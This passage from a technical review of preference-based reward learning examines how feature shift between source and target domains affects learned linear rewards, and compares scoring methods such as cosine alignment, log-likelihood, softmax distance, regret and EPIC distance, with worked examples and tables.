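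Without the linear assumption, the data must cover much more. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start from the condition that every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing, which is sufficient but not always necessary for identifying preferences. In a second experiment, they used responses that people had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, each with its own kind of prompt. When each goal always appeared with its own kind of prompt in training, three model designs reached only 53.5% to 54.9% accuracy on the unseen combinations. A better design helped only once the training data contained the missing combinations, with the best design reaching 58.9% when a tenth of the examples broke the pattern and 63.7% with an even mix.

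A feature may vary in only a few of the source pairs. *TILT* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) builds an extreme case for a regression problem with a single input. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the source, only one input in L is spread this way, and the rest are exactly 0. The function to be learned is 0 there whatever its coefficients, so the useful sample size is n/L instead of n. In the delivery example, if only one pair of routes in 20 differs in grass, 200 answers give about as much information about the grass weight as ten answers about pairs that all differ in grass. A histogram of the source would show that grass occurs, and a designer might wrongly conclude that the source covers it.

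### Where the error collects

Even when the linear model is exactly right, a limited number of answers leaves some weights uncertain, and the harm depends on how much the target varies in those directions. To calculate it, write δ for the difference in features between the two trajectories of a pair. An answer that was almost certain in advance teaches the learner little, and so does one about trajectories that barely differ. The *Fisher information* combines the two. For the choice formula, the information in an average source answer is

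I_S = β² · average of p(1 − p) δδᵀ,

where p is the probability that the person picks A, and δδᵀ is the table of all products δᵢδⱼ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the person is undecided. After n answers, with n reasonably large, the errors in the weights have a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n. If C_T is the average of δδᵀ over target pairs, the mean squared error in the target's reward differences is about

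Tr(C_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the features are uncorrelated, and one leaves out the factor p(1 − p), the trace is proportional to a simple sum: for each feature, divide its variance in the target by its variance in the source, and add up the results.

Suppose length and grass both have variance 1 in the target, but in the source length has variance 1 and grass has variance 0.04. The ratios of target variance to source variance sum to 1/1 + 1/0.04 = 26, and grass contributes 25 of that. The sum would be 2 if the variances were the same in both domains, so the learner would need 13 times as many answers to predict as well in the target as it would without the shift.

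Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a result of this form for a large class of models that includes logistic regression. ("Covariate shift" is the statistical term for feature shift.) They measure error by the loss in log-likelihood on the target, so the target's information matrix I_T replaces C_T. Fitting the source data by plain maximum likelihood gives an error of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case over true weights near a given point.

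The standard remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Ge and colleagues report that when the model is correct, this makes the estimate less precise because it discards information about the model's weights, which are the same in source and target. Reweighting would fail in the 15-feature testbed, where density ratios reach 10¹⁹. The trace there is about 15 with or without the shift, because the source and target variances match.

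In one of their examples, the target inputs in a logistic regression move a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the true answers, such as a feature the person doesn't care about. The trace still grows from about d, the number of features, to about d + r², because the learner's estimate for the irrelevant direction is never exactly zero. Confining the shift to features with a true weight of zero therefore doesn't make a benchmark easier, at least where the offset doesn't cancel.

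The next table shows the simple sum for shifts in ten of the 15 features. The correlated features come in pairs, and each pair contributes 2(1 − ρ_S ρ_T)/(1 − ρ_S²), where ρ_S and ρ_T are the correlations in source and target. The last column gives the error divided by the average variance of the true reward differences in the target. This ratio is a better guide to how hard ranking becomes.

| Change in ten of the 15 features | Trace | Error compared with no shift | Error as a share of true variance, compared with no shift |
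|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-valued in the target, as in Ellis and colleagues | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Same offset for every target trajectory | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread doubled in the target | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| Five pairs with correlation 0.9 in the source, 0 in the target | 58 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Variance 0.1 in the source, 1 in the target | 105 | 7 | 7 |
| Constant in the source | not defined | does not fall to zero | does not fall to zero |

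In every row but the last, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of answers n grows. With the correlated source, the learner needs 3.8 times as many answers to do as well as it would without the shift. If the ten features are constant in the source, the learner does best to set their weights to zero, and its mean squared error levels off at about two-thirds of the variance of the true reward differences, however many answers it gets. The theorem of Ge and colleagues doesn't cover this last case because it requires an invertible source information matrix.

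The figures are only a rough guide for short experiments, because the approximation holds only with enough answers. A preference learner may stop after a few dozen, when its starting assumptions still matter. The figures also apply to source pairs drawn at random. A learner that picks its own questions changes I_S, and can ask more often about pairs that differ in a rarely varied feature, if the source contains such pairs.

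### Changing one thing at a time

Testing a method on one source and one target shows whether it does well on that pair, but not which property of the shift explains the result. To find out, a designer can vary one property in steps, starting from no shift. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use this design to test ways of estimating a prediction model's error in a new population before deployment. Their study doesn't involve learning preferences, but the same construction applies to benchmarks that do.

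Their synthetic data have five features. In one experiment the target mean moves away from the source mean in ten steps, from a distance of 0 to a distance of 2, while the covariance stays fixed. They move it in the direction in which the model's predictions get worse, since a shift of the same size in another direction might have little effect. Another experiment leaves most of the target in place and moves a fraction λ of it to a distant region:

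(1 − λ) · N(μ, Σ) + λ · N(μ + au, Σ),

where u is the direction of the move and a its distance. A preference benchmark could use this to represent a target that is mostly familiar but contains a few unusual trajectories. For comparisons, this mixture has a real effect where a common offset has none, because some pairs consist of one ordinary and one unusual trajectory.

Ulichney and Coston also use hospital patient data. They train a model on patients from one hospital and estimate its error in three others, whose patients differ in age and ethnicity. Other patients from the first hospital serve as a no-shift control. An estimator that ignored the change in patients was roughly unbiased in the control but biased in the other three hospitals, which suggests that the shift caused the bias, rather than a general fault in the estimator.

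The starting point of a shift needs checking. In Ulichney and Coston's covariance experiment, the target covariance is the identity matrix plus (c − 1)uuᵀ, with c running from 0.5 to 2. The appendix gives the source a covariance of three times the identity. Unless that is a misprint, the source and target differ even at c = 1, where the target covariance is the identity. The target is then narrower than the source at every step, and raising c brings the two closer together along u. One estimator seemed to improve as c increased. Ulichney and Coston attribute this to its estimate staying constant, too high at first, while the true error rose toward it. Plotting the true value next to the estimates, as they do, makes such cases visible.

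It is often cleaner to move the source and keep the target fixed, because the test data then stay the same and harder test cases cannot explain a drop in performance. That explanation is possible when the target moves, as with the opposed pairs in the UltraFeedback experiment. Yamamoto and Wainwright keep the target fixed in two regression experiments. In one, the source moves away from the target through 21 levels. In the other, which has 4,096 features, ordinary training on the source, exact reweighting and their own method give almost the same error when source and target match, but their errors diverge as the source moves away.

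Changing the source features in a preference benchmark can also change how often the simulated person answers wrongly. If the designer lowers the variance of ten source features from 1 to 0.1 and keeps β at 7.7, the differences in reward shrink, and the share of wrong answers on random pairs rises from 5% to about 8%. Part of any loss in the target would then come from noisier answers. The designer can raise β to restore the 95% agreement, or run the benchmark with both values of β to separate the effect of noisier answers from that of the feature change.

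Ellis and colleagues report one source and one target for their synthetic testbed, without a no-shift control. Adding one would only require drawing all 15 target features from N(0, 1). For any given learned weights, the mean squared error in the reward differences would be practically the same in the control as in the shifted target, so a difference in any other score would be due to the two-valued distribution of the ten features.

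## Scoring learned weights and predicted choices

To find out whether a shift did harm, an experimenter has to score the learned reward, and knowing w* allows many ways to do this. Published benchmarks use at least seven scores that need no planner. Two of these depend only on the weights, so a change in the features cannot affect them.

A small example shows the differences. A person values two uncorrelated, normally distributed features equally, with w* = (1, 1). In the source, the first feature has variance 1 and the second only 0.01, so the person's answers reveal little about the second weight, and the learner estimates ŵ = (1, 0). In the target, both features have variance 1.

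### Comparing the weights

Cosine alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors,

cos(ŵ, w\*) = ŵ·w\* / (|ŵ| |w\*|),

where |w| is a vector's length. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Length has no effect on it, just as it has none on the rankings.

In the example, the cosine is 1/√2, or 0.71. The formula contains no features, so the value is the same in the source and the target. Yet these weights rank about 97% of random pairs correctly in the source and only 75% in the target. The cosine can also understate how well the learner predicts choices. Suppose the learner had learned ŵ = (1, −1) instead and the second feature were constant in the target. The cosine would be 0, the average for a random guess, but the learner would rank all target pairs correctly because the constant feature cancels in every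 comparison.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, looked for the same problem in robot planning. In one of their examples, a car-like robot balances path length against jerky motion. The user weights the two equally, at (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true weights. In one scene, the best path under the first estimate earns a true reward of −5.92 and the best path under the second earns −6.36, while the highest possible reward is −5.84. With the goal in a different place, only the second estimate leads to the best possible path.

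They also tested random weight vectors in three tasks, treating some as users' weights and all as possible estimates. The correlation between an estimate's cosine and the reward its path earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45 across tasks. For individual users and scenes, it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. The estimates were random, not learned, so many were probably worse than a learner would produce after a few dozen questions. Even so, the range is wide enough that a cosine from one task is a poor guide to behaviour in another.

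*Squared weight error* is the sum of the squared differences between learned and true weights. It is 1 in both domains of the example. Unlike the cosine, it depends on the lengths of the vectors. For instance, ŵ = (2, 2) ranks every pair correctly in any domain, but its squared error is 2, twice that of (1, 0). If the experimenter rescales both vectors to length one, the squared error equals 2 − 2cos(ŵ, w\*) and gives no information beyond the cosine. Ellis and colleagues use neither score in their testbed, because distances between weights are often a poor guide to how differently two rewards behave.

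### The posterior mean or the average sample

Two common ways to reduce a Bayesian learner's posterior over weights to one cosine are to take the cosine of the posterior mean and to average the cosines of the individual weight vectors. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally likely unit vectors, 60 degrees either side of the true weights. Their mean points in the right direction, so the cosine of the posterior mean is 1. Each vector has a cosine of 0.5, so the mean cosine is 0.5.

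Robotics papers use both versions under the name "alignment". In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues average the cosine over 100 posterior samples. Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 paper and Bıyık and colleagues' 2024 paper on batches of questions take the cosine of the posterior mean. All three papers credit the metric to the 2017 paper by Sadigh and colleagues. An alignment of 0.8 under one version is not equivalent to 0.8 under the other.

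For samples of length one, a simple identity connects the two:

mean cosine = (length of the average sample) × (cosine of the average sample).

The average of the samples is short when they disagree and close to length one when they agree. The mean cosine therefore reflects both how well the posterior is centred and how certain the learner is, and a query rule that shrinks the posterior quickly gets credit for both. The cosine of the mean measures only the centre. It is unstable at the start of a run, when the samples point in all directions and the direction of their very short average is mostly sampling noise.

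If a planner maximises expected reward, the posterior mean is the relevant estimate, because the average of linear rewards is the linear reward with the average weights. The estimate (1, 0) from the example could be the posterior mean of a learner that puts equal probability on (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cosine of the mean is then 0.71, while the mean of the two cosines is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

The same choice arises for every other score. Ellis and colleagues define their objective as the average score over the posterior, so a wide posterior lowers the objective even if the centre is right.

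### Comparing the rewards

Scores that use rewards instead of weights need a set of feature vectors, which the experimenter can take from the target. If e = ŵ − w* is the error in the weights and Σ is the target's covariance matrix, the mean squared error in the reward difference between two random target trajectories is 2eᵀΣe, as in the previous section. In the example, e = (0, −1), so the mean squared error is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 with the source's covariance and 2 with the target's. This is 1% of the variance of the true reward differences in the source and 50% in the target.

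This score responds to changes in variance and correlation and is unaffected by errors about features that are constant in the target. But it still depends on the length of the estimated weight vector. The estimate (2, 2) never ranks a pair wrongly, yet its mean squared error in the target is 4, equal to the variance of the true differences.

The Pearson correlation between true and learned rewards removes that dependence:

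r = ŵᵀΣw\* / √(ŵᵀΣŵ · w\*ᵀΣw\*).

If the experimenter rescales the learned reward to fit the true reward as closely as possible, the remaining squared error is a fraction 1 − r² of the true reward's variance. In the example, ŵᵀΣw* and ŵᵀΣŵ both equal 1 in each domain, while the variance of the true reward is 1.01 in the source and 2 in the target. The correlation therefore falls from 1/√1.01 ≈ 0.995 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

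The target value equals the cosine, and this is no coincidence. When the features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance σ², the matrix Σ is σ² times the identity. The variance cancels, leaving

r = ŵ·w\* / (|ŵ| |w\*|),

which is the cosine. More generally, the correlation depends on the features only through Σ. A shift that alters the shape of the feature distributions but keeps their variances and covariances cannot change it. The 15-feature testbed of Ellis and colleagues has such a shift, so for any learned weights the correlation there is practically equal to the cosine in both domains.

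Tung and colleagues measure accuracy in *CRED* with the correlation, but they compute it over a grid of feature vectors instead of trajectories. They take the range of each feature from trajectories sampled in the environment. If the grid contains every combination of values, the features on it are uncorrelated, and each feature's variance depends on its range. Suppose only one delivery route in 20 crosses any grass. The grid still spreads the grass feature evenly from zero to its maximum, so an error in the grass weight affects the score much more than it would among real routes. Such a score can reflect a change in a feature's range, but not a change in how often its values occur or in how features are correlated.

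### Counting pairs in the right order

A person who uses a learned reward may care less about the correlation than about how often it ranks two trajectories correctly. If the true and learned reward differences follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share is

1 − arccos(r)/π.

To see why, we can picture each pair as a point in a round two-dimensional cloud. The true reward difference is the point's position along one direction, and the learned difference is its position along another, at an angle of arccos(r) to the first. The two differences have opposite signs when the point lies in either of two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together, the wedges cover a fraction arccos(r)/π of the circle.

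In the example, the angle grows from 5.7 degrees in the source to 45 degrees in the target, and the share of correct rankings falls from 97% to 75%. By the same formula, a learner with r = 0.99 still gets 4.5% of pairs wrong. With normally distributed rewards, a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to 90% of pairs in the right order, although Tung and colleagues describe it as 95% accuracy. Their method's final correlations of 0.998 for the lunar lander, 0.979 for the tabletop and 0.906 for delivery would correspond to about 98%, 93% and 86%.

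Some researchers report Kendall's tau, the share of correct rankings minus the share of wrong ones. Tau would be 0.94 in the source and 0.50 in the target. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) bases its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties. The coefficient compares a person's own rankings with those a reward function implies, so it needs no true weights and also works with real people.

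The share of correctly ranked pairs can change with the shape of a feature's distribution even when the correlation stays the same. Suppose the second feature in the target takes values close to −1 or 1, as the shifted features of Ellis and colleagues do, while the first remains normal. The correlation is still 0.71. Because the learner's estimate omits the second feature, it misranks a pair only if the two trajectories differ more in that feature than in the first, and in the opposite direction. The second feature now barely differs in half of all pairs, so the share of correct rankings rises from 75% to about 79%. The arccos formula does not apply because the differences are no longer normal.

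A ranking score counts every pair equally, whether the rewards differ by 3 or by 0.01. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits its test pairs at the median true reward difference. The paper trains a model on a few human labels and many labels from a biased automatic teacher, and first tests this method on a linear reward with 20 features. The method's advantage is largest on the pairs with smaller differences. Splitting the target pairs in the two-feature example the same way shows that ŵ = (1, 0) correctly ranks 87.5% of the pairs with larger differences and 62.5% of the rest.

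Frankel and colleagues use three scores on 10,000 held-out pairs: the share ranked correctly, the squared weight error and the log-loss (the negative log-likelihood). Their main text gives only the ranking results. All 20 features follow the same standard normal distribution in training and testing, so there is no shift. The expected share of correct rankings is therefore 1 − arccos(cosine)/π, where the cosine is between the learned and true weight vectors. The measured share gives the same information as this cosine, with a sampling error of at most half a percentage point.

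It also matters whether the test labels contain errors. *ABC-Align* compares predictions with the error-free order in its main text, but its appendix refers to "ground-truth labels", a term it also uses for labels with simulated annotator noise. The difference is small here because the noise flips about 2.5% of labels for true weights of typical length, so perfect weights would score 100% against error-free labels and about 97.5% against noisy ones. With a noisier respondent, a learner could seem to level off early when it had reached the highest possible score.

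### Scoring the predicted probabilities

The *log-likelihood* accounts for how confident each prediction is, whereas a ranking score treats predictions of 51% and 99% alike. For each target pair, the learned weights and β give a probability for the trajectory that the person picked, and the score is the average logarithm of these probabilities. A perfect score is 0, and guessing 50% every time gives −0.69. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If the learner gave the chosen trajectory a probability of 1%, that pair contributes −4.6.

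With β = 1 and error-free answers, the learned weights in the example score −0.34 on source pairs and −0.50 on target pairs. These scores are hard to compare directly because the true weights also score differently in the two domains. They get −0.34 in the source and −0.27 in the target, where larger reward differences make the answers more predictable. The gap between the true and learned weights' scores is a better measure of the harm, and it grows from 0.004 in the source to 0.23 in the target.

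The gap also depends on β. In the target it is 0.04 at β = 0.1, where every prediction is close to 50%, and 1.29 at β = 7.7. At β = 7.7 the learned weights score −1.33, almost twice as bad as guessing, even though they rank three-quarters of the pairs correctly. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), in which users answer with a slider, warns that noise has a large effect on the log-likelihood, because a noisy user model reduces the penalty for wrong predictions. It describes the score as more suitable for comparing methods than for judging one on its own. Unlike scores based on w\*, the log-likelihood needs only a person's answers to test questions, so researchers can also use it in studies with real people.

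Ellis and colleagues add two log-likelihoods over a set of trajectory pairs that should represent the target. The first is the log-likelihood, under the learned weights, of the choices implied by the true weights, and the second swaps the two sets of weights. Each choice is the trajectory with the higher reward, without random errors. The second log-likelihood makes large mistakes count for more. If the trajectory with the higher learned reward has a much lower true reward, that choice has a very low probability under the true weights, and the penalty is roughly β times the difference in true reward.

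### Longer weights, better scores

When labels are error-free, the log-likelihood can improve even as the predicted probabilities become too extreme. Suppose the learned weights point in exactly the right direction and have length one, the features are standard normal, and β = 7.7. The average log-likelihood is then −0.060. Doubling the weights' length changes no ranking but raises the score to −0.030, and multiplying it by ten raises the score to −0.006. The weights always rank the labelled choice higher, so lengthening them moves its predicted probability closer to one and the score closer to zero.

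Drawing labels from the choice formula removes this incentive. The same weights then score −0.118 at the correct length, −0.147 at twice the length and −0.146 at half the length. Occasional wrong answers penalise overconfident predictions, so the score is highest when the predicted probabilities are right.

If the direction is slightly wrong, the score on error-free labels peaks at a finite weight length, because the penalty for wrongly ranked pairs grows with length. This best length depends on the error in direction, not on how reliably the person answers. With β = 1, weights in the direction (1, 0) score best at a length of about 12.8 on source pairs and 1.2 on target pairs. So if two learners have the same direction, the one with longer weights may score better in the source and worse in the target.

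The simplest remedy is to rescale all learned weights to the length of the true ones before scoring. The formula of Ellis and colleagues omits this step, so its first sum can rise with the length of the learned weights. Its second sum is unaffected because the choices made using the learned weights depend only on their direction. In their 2024 paper, Bıyık and colleagues added a held-out log-likelihood to the cosine, citing known drawbacks of alignment. Their simulated users never err, but a cap on the length of the weights keeps the score from rising without limit.

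Even with a cap, length affects the log-likelihood. The average of the two vectors 60 degrees either side of the truth has a length of 0.5. On error-free labels, with β = 1 and standard normal features, this average has a log-likelihood of −0.47, compared with −0.34 for a vector of length one in the same direction. Like the mean cosine, the log-likelihood then credits a learner for certainty as well as direction.

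The length of the learned weight vector also affects the squared weight error in *ABC-Align*. Frankel and colleagues add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each true reward difference, but fit the logistic choice formula with β = 1. The resulting answers are so reliable that the learned weights have to be about 3.5 times as long as w* to match them. With unlimited human labels, the fitted weights would point in the right direction but have an average squared error of more than 100. Setting all the weights to zero would give an average of 20.

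In practice the weights never get that far, because training stops after 2,000 steps that each change a weight by roughly 0.001 or less, so no weight moves much more than 2. The squared error therefore depends partly on when training stops. The paper reports that the squared error and log-loss show trends consistent with the ranking results. But a difference in squared error between two methods could come from the length of their weight vectors, which has no effect on ranking.

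### The softmax distance

The last score compares how two rewards distribute probability over a whole set of trajectories. For rewards R₁ to R_N, define

ρᵢ = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_N)).

The score uses the probability that a person with β = 1 would pick trajectory i if shown all N at once. It is the Euclidean distance between the list of these probabilities under the true reward and the list under the learned reward. Ellis and colleagues take it from earlier work, where it is called the ρ-projection, and recommend computing it on trajectories that represent the target. They use it alongside the log-likelihood and EPIC distance, another way of comparing reward functions, and also use these measures to choose questions.

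Three trajectories with true rewards 2, 1 and 0 show what the distance emphasises. Their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the learned reward swaps the top two, giving 1, 2 and 0, the first two probabilities change places and the distance is

√2 × (0.665 − 0.245) ≈ 0.59.

Swapping the bottom two gives only

√2 × (0.245 − 0.090) ≈ 0.22.

Both mistakes put one of the three pairs in the wrong order, and they have the same squared reward error and correlation (0.5). The softmax distance is almost three times as large for the first mistake because it involves the best trajectory. This weighting makes sense if a planner will pick from the top of the list, but it is less useful if the reward must also rank mediocre trajectories.

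The emphasis depends on the scale of the rewards. With rewards of 20, 10 and 0, swapping the top two gives a distance of 1.41, the largest possible, and swapping the bottom two gives less than 0.0001. With rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the two swaps give nearly the same distance, 0.049 and 0.045. Adding a constant to all rewards has no effect, but multiplying them does. If the learner gets the order right but doubles every reward, from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, the distance is 0.25, slightly more than for swapping the bottom two.

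For normally distributed rewards and a large number N of trajectories, the squared distance is approximately

(exp(ŵᵀΣŵ) + exp(w\*ᵀΣw\*) − 2 exp(ŵᵀΣw\*)) / N.

With 10,000 trajectories, the two-feature example gives a distance of about 0.002 in the source and 0.02 in the target. These distances are small because each trajectory has a very small probability. They shrink as N grows, so distances from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

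The next table lists all seven scores for the example. The log-likelihood uses β = 1 and error-free answers, and the softmax distance uses 10,000 trajectories. The last column shows the reverse case, in which the second feature is constant in the target.

| Score | ŵ = (1, 0), source | ŵ = (1, 0), target | ŵ = (1, −1), target with second feature constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine alignment | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
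| Squared weight error | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean squared error in reward differences | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| Correlation of rewards | 0.995 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 97% | 75% | 100% |
| Log-likelihood | −0.34 | −0.50 | −0.34 |
| Softmax distance | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0 |

A good score on random target pairs does not guarantee good behaviour when a planner searches for the trajectory with the highest learned reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions under which the resulting regret can still be high.

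In the 15-feature testbed, the shift leaves the first four scores in the table practically unchanged if the learned weights are held fixed. Ranking and log-likelihood can change, but only slightly, because the reward differences stay close to normal. The softmax distance is the most likely to change, because it depends most on the trajectories with the highest rewards, and a two-valued feature has no extreme values. Among 10,000 target trajectories, about ten have all ten shifted features at the value the person prefers, so nearly all the difference between their rewards comes from the five unshifted features.

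Again, this matters more when the true weights are longer. At length one, the best of 10,000 trajectories with normal features has a probability of only about 0.3%, and no small group dominates the score. At a length of 3.8, which is typical if the experimenter does not rescale the weights, the best trajectory has a probability of roughly 20%, and near-ties among the top trajectories can change the distance considerably.

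## Scoring by reward distance and by regret

A planner uses a learned reward to pick one trajectory, so an experimenter can score the reward by how good that pick is. *Regret* is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward. If ξ\* is the best available trajectory under the true weights and ξ̂ is the best under the learned weights, then

regret = w\*·φ(ξ\*) − w\*·φ(ξ̂).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the two picks are equally good. In the earlier park example, the learner sent the delivery robot along route B, which had a true reward of −4.1, instead of route A, which had a true reward of −3.3, so the regret was 0.8.

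Both terms depend on which trajectories are available, so the same learned weights can have a different regret in each domain. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes there and the regret is zero. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Watching the agent while A is reachable would not reveal the mistake, but checking how the learner ranks all three pairs would.

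The best choice can also change when every state stays reachable. In a nine-square grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same route as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under one of them shifts to the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a "cliff" with a penalty of 4.

*Relative reward*, which is closely related to regret, compares the true reward earned by planning with the learned weights to the true reward earned by planning with the true weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* describes it as "not global", because it holds only for the scenarios where the experimenter ran the planner. A transfer benchmark should therefore measure regret in the target. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and separately reports the squared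 error of the learned reward in the source.

Doubling the true weights doubles the regret, so researchers often normalise it. Wilde and colleagues use the *path error*, which is the regret divided by the lowest possible true cost. In the park, the chosen path costs 4.1 and the best path costs 3.3, so the regret is 0.8 and the path error is 24%. If the restaurant moves and every route gains a kilometre of paved ground, the costs become 15.1 and 14.3. The path error falls to 6%, although the robot makes the same mistake and the regret is still 0.8. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by dividing by the gap between the best and worst possible results.

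### When the planner fails

In a synthetic testbed with 10,000 listed trajectories, a program can find the best one by checking them all. In most robot tasks it has to search, and the search can fail, so a bad result may come from a poor planner even when the reward is good.

An experiment in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this effect can be. Agents had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Those trained on the true reward earned 9.6 on average. Those trained on a version with extra hints about the distance to the goal, which do not change the best behaviour, earned 12.0. Agents trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 10.8, so the learned reward seemed to beat the true one.

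Wilde and colleagues had a similar problem in their driving task, where the optimiser sometimes returned a path that was not the best. They compared each result with paths generated in advance and used one of those if it was better. This reduces the error but cannot rule it out.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a score that needs no planner. It compares the rewards of single steps, or *transitions*. A transition goes from state s to state s′ through action a and has reward R(s, a, s′). The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its steps, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

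The first stage removes *potential shaping*, a change to the reward of the form

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state. The hints about distance in the bouncing-balls task are an example. Along a trajectory, what one step adds for reaching a state the next step subtracts for leaving it. Over a long run only −Φ of the starting state is left, which no policy can influence, so shaping cannot change which policy is best. To remove it, EPIC replaces each reward with

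C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E stands for the average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. Suppose there are two places, X and Y, with Φ(X) = 0, Φ(Y) = 10 and γ = 0.9, and the reward consists only of shaping. Moving from X to Y earns 9, moving back earns −10, staying at X earns 0 and staying at Y earns −1. The average reward for a step from Y is −5.5, for a step from X it is 4.5, and over all four steps it is −0.5. The move from X to Y therefore gets

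9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0,

as it should.

The second stage computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions that the experimenter chooses, called the *coverage distribution*. The last stage converts it to a distance,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite. The square root makes the distance obey the triangle inequality, which is useful when the true reward is slow to compute. If a faster substitute lies within ε of the true reward, a learned reward is at most ε further from the true reward than from the substitute.

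Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K limits how far the agent's behavior can depart from the coverage distribution. At any time, the best policy under each of the two rewards may make a transition at most K times as often as that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. If either policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply. The bound holds for any environment that meets the condition on K, including one that the learner has never encountered.

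The bound is loose, however. If every reward is either 1 or −1, the regret cannot exceed 2/(1 − γ). Since K is at least 1, the bound adds nothing to this limit unless D is below 1/8. With uniform coverage of nine squares and five actions, K can be as high as 405. There is also no bound in the other direction. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good, and the regret is zero even for a completely wrong reward.

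### Feature vectors without states

The 15-feature testbed of Ellis and colleagues consists of feature vectors for whole trajectories. It has no states or actions, so the averages in EPIC's first stage cannot be computed. The other two stages can still be applied to the total reward of each trajectory. Gleave and colleagues call the result Episode Return Correlation (ERC) and use it as a baseline. ERC can wrongly give equivalent rewards a large distance when they differ by shaping and starting states are random. In a task where a point moves along a line, ERC gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. This weakness does not matter for the 15-feature testbed, because bare feature vectors have no shaping to remove.

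If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the correlation equals the cosine alignment, and the ERC distance is √((1 − cosine)/2). Wilde and colleagues call the square of this distance, (1 − cosine)/2, the *weight error*.

With normally distributed features, the same number also gives the average regret. Among N random trajectories, the one with the highest learned reward lies on average m standard deviations above the mean of the learned reward, where m depends on N. If the correlation between the rewards is r, its true reward lies on average only r·m standard deviations above the mean. The best true reward is at m and the worst at −m, so the share of the range lost is

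(m − rm) / 2m = (1 − r)/2.

For r = 0.95, that is 2.5%. With 10,000 trajectories, m is 3.85, so the regret is about 0.19 if the true weights have length one and the features have unit variance. In such a testbed, cosine, correlation, ERC distance and average regret give the same ranking of learners.

This link does not hold for the two-valued features in the target of Ellis and colleagues. If a planner could set each shifted feature freely to −1 or 1, only the sign of its learned weight would matter. With a true weight of 0.26, a learned weight of 0.05 would add no regret, while −0.05 would add 2 × 0.26 = 0.52. A planner choosing from 10,000 random trajectories has slightly less freedom, but its regret can still differ from its regret in a no-shift control with the same cosine.

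### A maze with a moved wall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the EPIC distance predicts performance in a new environment. In their PointMaze task, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The test maze has the same true reward but a wall in a different place, and a policy trained in the first maze runs straight into it.

They learned rewards in the first maze with four methods, using synthetic data generated from the true reward. One method fitted the reward values directly, another used preferences between short trajectories, and the other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. Then they trained new policies on each learned reward in both mazes, with nine runs per reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

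| Reward | EPIC distance, random actions | EPIC distance, expert actions | EPIC distance, mixture | True return, first maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
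| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

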